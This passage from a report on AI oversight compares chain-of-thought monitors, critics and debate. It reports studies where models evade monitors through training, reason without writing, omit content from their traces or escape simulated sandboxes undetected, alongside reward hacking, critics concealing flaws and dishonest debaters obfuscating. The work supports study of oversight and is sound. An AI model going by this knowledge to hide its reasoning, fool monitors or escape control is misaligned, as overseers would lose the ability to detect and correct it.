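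| Actions alone | Tool calls, their results and the reply | Before or after each action |

Judging each step requires much more reading if the monitor rereads the trace so far every time. For ten steps of equal length, it reads 55 step-lengths instead of 10, and for fifty steps it reads 1,275 instead of 50. A running summary avoids most of the rereading, but the monitor can't use any detail the summary omits when it judges later steps.

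The benefit of judging early depends on how quickly harm can follow. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's later analysis indicated that a chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. With that much warning, a verdict at the end of each trace might have been soon enough, but an improper refund leaves much less time to respond.

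### A test on physics solutions

*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, by Yeadon and colleagues, compares several of these arrangements on the same traces. Three models each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, giving 237 traces. Current models still fail many of the exam's questions. Yeadon's team planted no errors, so the models made every mistake themselves.

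Each trace received one label for whether its final answer was correct and another for its first false step. A step is false if it contains an untrue claim about the problem, the physics or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as a false step, but a false claim made along the way does. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, two language models debated the labels for all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 traces were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but contained a false step.

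Eight models of widely varying ability then served as monitors. In the basic whole-trace condition, the monitor read the problem and the complete solution, but had no reference answer. It reported whether any step was false, which false step came first and how confident it was. In the stepwise condition, the monitor saw the solution only up to the current step and judged that step alone. The trace was rejected if the monitor flagged any step.

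| Average over eight monitors | One step at a time | Whole trace | Whole trace with trusted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Informedness (J) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Faulty traces where the monitor named the exact step | 19.6% | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Faulty traces missed | 42.2% | 38.3% | 16.5% |

### Why stepwise monitoring did worse

Stepwise and whole-trace monitoring differ little in balanced accuracy, and the stepwise figure falls within the whole-trace 95% interval of 0.605 to 0.666. The evidence for a difference in locating the error is stronger, because the stepwise rate of 19.6% is below the whole-trace interval of 21.2% to 31.2%. The choice of monitor mattered far more than the choice between stepwise and whole-trace monitoring. In the whole-trace condition, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.844 for Claude Fable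 5.

The monitors missed more faulty traces when they judged step by step than when they read whole traces, even though rejecting a trace on any flag should raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The averages also imply that the stepwise monitors rejected about 35% of sound traces, roughly the same share as when they read whole traces. Something other than accumulated false alarms must have made them worse.

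One likely reason is that the stepwise monitors could not see later steps. A reader who reaches a strange conclusion can go back and look for the mistake, and Yeadon and colleagues suggest that monitors rely heavily on the end of a trace. The instructions may also have contributed, because the stepwise prompt told the monitor to assume that earlier steps had already been checked. A monitor that passed the first false step therefore had little reason to flag the steps that followed from it. By contrast, monitors that read whole traces caught about 21% of faulty traces only by flagging a step after the first false one.

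The stepwise condition hid the later steps, asked for many verdicts instead of one, and combined those verdicts with the strictest rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unit size. A cleaner test would show the monitor the complete trace in both conditions, and ask for a verdict on each step in one and on the whole trace in the other. Yeadon and colleagues offer their result as evidence that monitoring a model while it reasons can be much harder than reviewing its reasoning afterwards, but decline to quantify the difference.

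Weak monitors still raise too many false alarms to be used step by step. In the stepwise condition, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of sound traces, while Fable 5 flagged 3.3%. If errors were independent and every trace had ten steps, the false-alarm rates per step would be about 16% and 0.3%. A monitor would need a rate close to Fable 5's before it could be allowed to interrupt a model at every step.

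### How well experts agree on the first false step

Step-level verdicts are hard to check because human annotators often disagree about where the error is. In a pilot, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators label the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 85.9% on whether the trace contained an error, and 43.4% on the exact step, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps count as a match. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models chose the same step in 51.4% of the cases where both named one, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

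Uesato's raters agreed much more closely about first mistakes, but they were reading grade-school arithmetic. Physics derivations leave more room for dispute. The pilot annotators argued most about exploratory reasoning, where it can be hard to tell whether a model has asserted a false claim or is only trying it out.

This disagreement limits what any score for locating errors can mean. If two experts often pick different steps, a monitor that names the labelled step 26.1% of the time is performing better than that figure suggests. But unclear labels don't fully explain the low score, because monitors without the answer found the labelled step only 38.2% of the time even on the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final standard all chose the same one. Accepting a neighbouring step did not improve the results either, once Yeadon's team corrected for the higher odds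 of a lucky guess. On material this hard, the step number is useful for deciding where a reviewer should start reading, but the labels for whether a trace contains an error are more reliable.

### What a trusted answer adds

Giving the monitors the correct final answer raised their mean balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Most of the gain came from comparing final answers rather than from better checking of the reasoning. A program that flagged a trace whenever its final answer was wrong, without reading the steps, would score 0.888. It would catch 83 of the 107 faulty traces and raise no false alarms, but it would miss the other 24, which reached the right answer despite a false step.

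With the trusted answer, the monitors' catch rate on wrong answers rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 traces with right answers and false steps, it fell by 8.3 points (95% interval: −19.6 to +3.0). There is no evidence that the trusted answer helped where monitors had to check the reasoning itself, even though the prompt warned that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Among traces with right answers, balanced accuracy was close to chance both without the trusted answer (0.586) and with it (0.597).

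Of those 24 errors, 22 did little damage because the model repaired them or made them while exploring, or because they concerned a side claim or a calculation that did not affect the result. The other two traces reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In one, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a player fits a mute to the bridge. It correctly answered that the frequency falls, but its argument was about amplitude. Two cases are far too few to show how well monitors catch this kind of failure, which is the one that most resembles reward hacking.

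Yeadon and colleagues then tested how much the monitors depended on the answer by supplying false ones. Seven monitors reread 82 traces with wrong answers, but the prompt presented each trace's own wrong answer as known to be correct. The flagging rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had named the exact false step when reading without an answer. Monitors passed only 1.1% of those traces when given the true answer, but 55.4% when given the false one.

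The reverse test used 50 sound traces, with another model's wrong answer presented as correct. Flagging rose by 58.0 points, and 82.9% of the new flags were on a step inside the reasoning instead of the conclusion, so a reviewer would have seen specific criticisms of sound steps. Greater ability did not protect against false reference answers. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces when it had no reference answer and 19.2% when it was given a false one.

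Reference answers are wrong often enough for this to matter outside an experiment. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon's team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

Asking monitors for a verdict before revealing the correct answer helps only partly. When monitors gave a verdict first and then saw the answer, they identified the exact false step in 41.8% of faulty traces, the best result in the study. But they also withdrew some correct flags on traces that reached the right answer. It would be safer to keep the first verdict on record and compare the answers as a separate check, since the two checks detect different faults.

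### Segments and turning points

A monitor can also judge stretches longer than a single step but shorter than the whole trace. Yan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor, OwlSight, to answer a question about a trace, such as whether the model leaked an email password. They split traces too long to read at once into overlapping windows and repeated the question and the task with each one. During training, they averaged the two highest window scores to get the score for the trace.

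Averaging the two highest window scores is a compromise between taking the maximum and averaging all the windows. If one of ten windows scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the maximum is 0.9, the top-two average is 0.5, and the overall mean is 0.18. A fault that appears in only one window therefore counts for less than it would under the maximum, though some faults appear in two because the windows overlap. Windows also work better for detecting a leaked password than for detecting a contradiction between steps 3 and 40, because those two steps may never appear in the same window.

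OwlSight's results show that a monitor's performance depends on the question it is given as well as the portion of text it reads. Yan and colleagues score monitors by multiplying the catch rate by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly passes. When these scores were multiplied by 100 and averaged over eleven categories, OwlSight scored 69.6 on narrow questions about a specific behaviour and 66.8 on broad ones, such as whether the model deferred to pressure. The best general-purpose model scored 68.3 on the narrow questions and 55.1 on the broad ones. A coin toss scores 25 on this measure, whereas guessing scores zero on informedness. OwlSight scored 18.0 on narrow questions about reward hacking, but a monitor that flags few cases and raises few false alarms can score that low and still be informative.

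A monitor can also judge the reasoning only when the model's working answer changes. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, argue that consulting a monitor after every step is inefficient, and that long stretches with no change in the working answer add noise to the monitor's training. They trained models to write a marker and their current best answer whenever that answer changed. Each newly proposed answer was then a natural unit for the monitor to judge.

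The method was tested in a grid game where an agent has to reach objects without breaking rules about hazards. The monitor checked each action the agent proposed in its reasoning and kept the latest safe one. It recovered a safe action from 80% of the traces that would otherwise have ended in an unsafe one, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%. However, the monitor was a nearly perfect set of rules, and language models did poorly at the same job. The method also relies on the monitored model to mark its own turning points, so a monitor that reads only the marked passages would miss any unmarked plan.

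### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

A monitor can also ignore the trace and read only what the model did. Baker and colleagues (2025) made an early case for reading the trace in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later paper from OpenAI, credits them with showing that reading the trace is useful in practice for detecting reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

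OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) made the comparison more broadly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict a property of interest of a model's behaviour. In some tests, the testers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model. In others, the model works on problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps it took. A third group covers properties that testers can measure directly, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

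In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked substantially better than reading only actions and final outputs. More thinking time also helped the monitor more when it could see the reasoning, at least when the monitored model was o4-mini. But monitoring worked poorly in some cases, including a sycophancy test where monitorability was very low.

Some of these tests favour the trace by design. A list of actions may show that a model chose the wrong answer, but it seldom shows that a hint caused the choice. The trace's advantage could be smaller when the harm is plain from the actions, as when a model issues a refund without checking eligibility. The comparison also varies only what the monitor sees, so it doesn't show whether a monitor that reads the reasoning should judge it one step at a time.

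OpenAI found two ways to make a model's reasoning trace more useful for monitoring. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a developer could have a smaller model reason for longer, though this would take more computation and might slightly reduce capability. The developer could also ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, and let the monitor read the new reasoning. This improved monitoring more than showing the monitor only the model's reply. Because the question comes after the original response, an overseer can reserve it for cases that already look suspicious.

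### How much of the reasoning is still visible

Monitoring a trace, whether by step or as a whole, assumes that the model writes down the reasoning that matters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little ability to shape their traces on request. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examined how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces.

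The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same trend in its tests of new models. In the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Judging smaller steps doesn't help a monitor if the model never writes those steps down.

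Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. That favours reading long traces in full, or at least at many points, because a model that conceals something in one passage may reveal it in another. The tests explicitly told models what to leave out, so they do not show how often models conceal things unprompted.

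AISI also measured how well monitors work without the trace. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The rise may partly reflect greater skill at escaping, since a failed attempt doesn't count as an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

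Reading actions instead of the trace is an uncertain fallback. In interviews for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report AISI published in May, experts disagreed about whether monitoring and controlling actions would be enough to prevent harm. For now, an overseer who can see both the trace and the actions has good reason to read both. The case for reviewing each tool call separately grows stronger as traces become less complete.

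Developers can make a model's reasoning less informative by training the model against a monitor, so that flagged reasoning lowers its reward. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that may repair this. It rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output and uses no monitor. It improved monitorability in a model that earlier training had taught to evade a monitor.

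## Using a critic: one alleged flaw or a verdict on the whole answer

In the physics study, monitors often flagged a faulty trace without naming the false step, so a reviewer would have to search for it. A critic is meant to shorten that search by listing alleged flaws in a model's answer, usually with a quotation and a reason for each.

The overseer can then judge each alleged flaw separately and reject the answer if a serious one turns out to be real, which makes the unit of judgment a single allegation. Alternatively, the overseer can read the answer and the critique together and give one verdict on the answer. The unit is then still the whole answer, and the critique only gives the overseer more to consider.

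### How a criticism narrows the check

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give the example of a user who wants a Python function that opens files but refuses any outside the folder `/safedir`. A model might answer with this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
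    return open(full)
```

Without help, an overseer has to think of every kind of path a user might supply. If a critic points out that the function accepts `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, the overseer has only one line and one input to check. The path starts with the right characters but lies outside the folder, so the answer is wrong.

Suppose the developer fixes this by adding a slash, so that the test looks for `/safedir/`. The function is still unsafe, because someone could place a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) inside the folder. The link's own path passes the test, and Python then opens whatever the link points to. The critic in the original example mentioned links, but the one repair it named compares only the text of the paths, so that repair alone would not stop them.

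One confirmed flaw shows that an answer is faulty, but refuting every flaw the critic alleges doesn't show that the answer is sound. An overseer who checks only the alleged flaws will miss any that the critic missed. If the critic names the real fault in 80% of faulty answers and the overseer recognises it 90% of the time, the overseer will catch 72% of faulty answers this way. Invented flaws cause false alarms. If the critic alleges four in every sound answer, and the overseer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each, the overseer will reject about 19% of sound answers.

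### Early experiments with summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a longer text. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws.

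The extra flaws could have been bad suggestions that people accepted. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had writers hide a flaw in some summaries and later check whether others had found it. People with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from people with help to be valid, and 73% of those from people without it. Because people with help listed more flaws, these figures imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

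The critiques also changed verdicts on whole summaries. For summaries written by the model, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when people saw critiques. It is unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate, since there was no objective way to measure a summary's quality.

McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the team used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

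Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest sum of a quality score and a bonus for each comment. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, and the researchers did not know which setting would be best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so the drafts seem to have helped more as lists to check than as prompts to search for other bugs.

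These comparisons used programs with known bugs, so they can't give a false-alarm rate for programs without bugs. CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a first rater had called flawless, and people then checked the ones it flagged. They confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of those. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference may arise because people checked only the answers CriticGPT had flagged.

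OpenAI later deployed a code reviewer that makes fewer comments in order to avoid false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of a comment:

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

A comment is worth making when *p* exceeds (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*), where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the harm it prevents if correct, *V* is the effort of checking it, and *F* is the further harm from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment on a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it is at least 21% likely to be correct, but for a bug that would waste 15 minutes the threshold is 60%.

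Trębacz and colleagues use the opposite priority when they train models to write code, because automated graders can be over-sensitive when no person has to deal with each false alarm. They also found that the critic caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole code repository and could run code, so what the critic can see matters as well as what the overseer can see.

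### When one critique helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether critiques make verdicts on whole answers more accurate. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The judge saw the full problem and answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. The code tests used 976 competition problems, and the logic tests used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids.

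In the main baseline, called one-sided advocacy or consultancy, the answering model defended its answer with no critic. In the full debate, both sides argued over two rounds. Elasky and colleagues also tested a shorter version, in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening critique, and compared it with showing the judge the answer alone. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and wrong answers.

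| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain, debate over advocacy | Change in J from one critique | Judge checked for itself: answer alone → with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | +0.37 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | +0.33 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | +0.25 | 98% → 100% |
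| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | −0.04 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | +0.04 | 61% → 25% |

The changes in J come from the shifts in agreement that Elasky and colleagues report for correct and wrong answers. The last column covers only correct verdicts and shows how often the judge worked through the problem instead of relying on what it had read. The small changes in macro-F1 for the last two pairs are consistent with no effect, though the tests could have missed gains of up to about three to five points.

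Critiques corrected different errors for different judges. With one critique, Qwen3.5-35B rejected 35.0 percentage points more of the wrong answers, while its rejection rate for correct answers barely changed. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many correct answers. With the critique, it rejected 33.3 points fewer of them, but also 8.5 points fewer of the wrong answers.

Most of the benefit came from the opening critique. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without the later arguments, and macro-F1 did not differ detectably. When a second model independently answered the code problems and defended its own answer instead of critiquing the first model's, the judge did no better than with one model in the first Qwen pair and did worse in the second.

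Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critique to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This was true of the first three pairs, but the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Comparing how well a model checks answers with how well it produces them was a poor way to predict whether its critiques would help, because every model was better at checking.

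The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claim instead of repeating it. If the critic says a program fails on an empty list, the judge should work out what the program does with an empty list. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique. It seems to have replaced its own checking with the opinion of a critic no better than itself, which would explain why its accuracy barely changed.

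These conditions are plausible, but five pairs can't separate their effects, because both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two. A stronger judge also gains less from a critique. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model as judge raised macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801 when the judge saw only the answer, but left it at about 0.85 when the judge also saw one critique. With the stronger judge, debate's advantage over advocacy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

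The gain from debate also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the answering model's defence and to work through an example. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge did better under advocacy and about the same in debate, which reduced the gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more robust estimate for this pair.

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 with a critique was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge's checking added little to the critic's verdict. Checking could matter more if the critic were dishonest, but the critics in this study argued for what they believed. The study shows that a critique can help a judge reach a verdict on a whole answer if the judge examines the critique's claims, but it did not compare verdicts on single flaws with verdicts on whole answers.

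### Checking whether the reported flaws are real

Another model can check the critic's claims. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic that reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They first rewarded the critic for matching experts' scores:

reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

If an expert scored a proof at 0, a critic that also gave it 0 earned the full reward, even if every flaw it listed was invented.

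Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. It rates a critique 0 if none of the alleged flaws is real and 0.5 if only some are. They multiplied this rating by the original reward, so the critic could no longer earn the full reward by giving the right score for false reasons. The average rating of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second checker supplied both the reward and the ratings, so the critic may partly have learned to satisfy it.

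The second check looks only for invented flaws, so it is instructed to accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. To find missed flaws, Shao and colleagues generate many independent critiques of the same proof. They then run the second check several times on each critique that reports a problem and decide by vote whether to accept it. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score are accepted, the proof gets that score. If no critique finds a genuine problem, the proof gets 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out of the training data. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling.

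In its hardest tests, the system ran 64 checks on each proof. If each check had an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, all 64 would miss it 3.8% of the time. But Mohammadi found that repeated verdicts from one model tend to share errors, so the real chance of a miss is probably higher. Human experts still gave the system's proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam, and the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks.

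### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Detecting that an answer is wrong and explaining why are different skills. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets that test them separately, covering medicine, science and mathematics, programming, law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked the errors or checked errors that a model had introduced. A model under test first classifies a solution as flawed or not, then identifies the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was close to the best models at detecting that a solution was flawed, but well behind them at identifying the flaw.

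A verdict on the whole answer hides this difference. For 648 programming problems, Recchia and colleagues collected explanations from GPT-4 that correctly said whether a program worked. Reviewers found flaws in 323 of the explanations. An overseer who scored only the verdicts would have counted all 648 as successes.

Faulty explanations are also harder to criticise when their conclusion is right. The human baseline matched the reference account of what was wrong with an explanation 59.6% of the time when its verdict was wrong, but 26.4% of the time when its verdict was right and its reasoning was faulty. Some mismatches may reflect different descriptions of the same problem or real disagreement, since another model judged whether the accounts matched.

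Experts often disagree about individual claims as well. In the surgery data, at least one of two clinicians objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598 of them. A team that uses single flaws as its unit therefore needs a way to record a claim as disputed. Otherwise, it will count some reasonable disagreements as errors by the critic or the overseer.

### How a critic can mislead the overseer

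A critic can make a sound answer fail by inventing flaws, or raise so many that the overseer tires and pays less attention to the real ones. Judging each allegation separately limits the damage, because each false claim must pass its own check. When the overseer gives one verdict on the whole answer, a long list of flaws is more likely to create a bad impression even if none of them is serious. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

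A critique's tone or apparent authority may also influence the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) attached labels to pairs of responses and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between them. Both models favoured responses labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's or a model's. This evidence is indirect because the labels were on answers, not critiques, but it is a reason to hide the critic's identity from a model judge.

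People can also come to trust an answer too much while checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right. After researching the model's answers online, participants became more confident in them, even when they were wrong. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. An opposing critique may therefore help with wrong answers but make people doubt some correct ones.

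A flaw that the critic leaves out is harder to detect than one it invents, because the overseer has nothing to check. At the refund desk, a critic could report a spelling mistake in the reply but not mention that the eligibility check was skipped. The overseer would confirm that the spelling mistake is real and might still approve the payment.

Saunders and colleagues looked for faults that a model could detect but did not state. They had the model choose the better of two answers in two ways, using either its own estimate of whether each contained a flaw or the severity of its written critiques after people had checked them. For summaries, the model's estimates picked better answers, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. This doesn't show deliberate concealment, because the model may have used clues it couldn't put into words, such as a careless writer's style. For addition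 problems and reading comprehension, the written critiques did better.

The risk is greater when a model criticises its own work. Shao and colleagues found that their proof writer tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scored 1, a wrong proof scored 0.24 if the model accurately reported its errors, and a wrong proof that the model called correct scored 0. Another approach is to train the critic against the answering model, as some forms of debate do.

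OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are also the same model. To check whether the reviewer is lenient toward the model's code, Trębacz and colleagues compare its comments on human-written and model-written changes. Authors changed their code after 53% of comments on human-written changes and 46% of comments on model-written ones. The team sees no sign of meaningfully weaker oversight, but this comparison can't reveal flaws that the reviewer never mentions. Planting known faults in model-written code would test more directly whether the reviewer fails to report them.

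### How long the overseer needs

The studies with human overseers timed different tasks, and none reports how long it takes to confirm or refute one alleged flaw. Contractors in the CriticGPT study took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one program. People took up to about ten minutes to judge summaries. With a model's critiques, they found more flaws in about the same time, so each flaw took less time to find.

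Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, came closer to measuring the time needed to check a critique. Participants answered exam questions, compared two earlier answers, or compared two critiques of those answers. In Chinese reading comprehension, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for answering to 13.9 for comparing answers and 10.3 for comparing critiques, while accuracy rose from 71.6% to 78.7% and then 84.4%. In mathematics, the time stayed at about 15 minutes while accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.6%.

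These times leave out the earlier work that each participant could read. When people did all of that work, one final verdict in the reading task took about 74 minutes in total, and a majority vote among first-level critiques was just as accurate for similar effort. The saving is larger when models write the answers and critiques. For mathematics answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, people took 25.4 minutes to compare two answers, with 68.8% accuracy, and 21.3 minutes to compare two critiques, with 70.3% accuracy. With another layer of critiques, they took 22.9 minutes and were 65.6% accurate, so there was no sign that further layers made the overseer's job easier.

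## Judging a debate: the whole exchange or one disputed sub-claim

A critic's allegation may be wrong, and the overseer may not be able to tell. Debate deals with this by letting the answering model and the critic reply to each other until the dispute reaches something the judge can settle. In most experiments, the judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether the original answer is right. In recursive debate, the debaters narrow the dispute in each round, and the judge decides the winner by ruling only on the last small sub-claim.

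### How a debate narrows to one sub-claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to compete for a human judge's verdict. In one of their examples, about where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge might favour Bali after the opening answers, Alaska after the objection, and Bali again after the reply. Even if the judge feels sure earlier, the debate should therefore continue until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

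The debaters never compare beaches or weather. They follow one line of argument out of many, and a debater who switches to another, for example by suggesting Hawaii, loses. This keeps debates short, but the line they follow is good evidence about all the others only if both debaters chose their best replies.

Irving and colleagues also describe a stricter version. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't count all the primes. So the debater also states how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. After about 40 halvings, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

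*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to ordinary work, in which one model writes a large pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) and a second model reviews it.

1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function through that input, step by step, to show that the value is right.
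3. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, where the function calls a library, and claims that the library behaves differently.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented.

The judge now only has to look up which version of the library is in production. The unit of judgment has shrunk from the pull request to this one fact, so the judge doesn't have to understand the rest of the code.

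The judge has to be able to check that fact independently. Irving and colleagues note that debate can't settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The verdict on the fact also has to be good evidence about the pull request. If the coder is right about the version, the reviewer's objection fails, but this supports the pull request only if the reviewer would have found a real bug had there been one. An overseer who checks a critic's list of flaws has the same problem, but in recursive debate a single failed objection can decide the whole case.

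The judge needs to read very little if the opponent always finds the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debater who writes out every step of a computation and an opponent who points to one step as wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* simple logical steps, that is log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The debaters in this model are all-powerful, so the opponent can always find the wrong step, but real debaters often can't.

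### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update*, by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, reported in 2020 on tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters could dodge questions and steer attention away from their weak points, so the researchers made the debates recursive. In each round, both sides stated claims and objections, then one disputed claim was chosen under the rules for the next round, and the final round decided the winner.

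Judging only the last claim gave dishonest debaters new ways to mislead. They could make a set of true claims that together gave a false impression, because the opponent could dispute only one. Barnes and Christiano responded by letting debaters also dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Dishonest debaters could also make an ambiguous statement early and settle its meaning later, once they saw which meaning would help. For models, Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can later question the copy, whose answers can't depend on which part of the argument is disputed.

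They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts, at least one of which must be false, but neither side can tell which. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater denies that it has any by choosing some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number.

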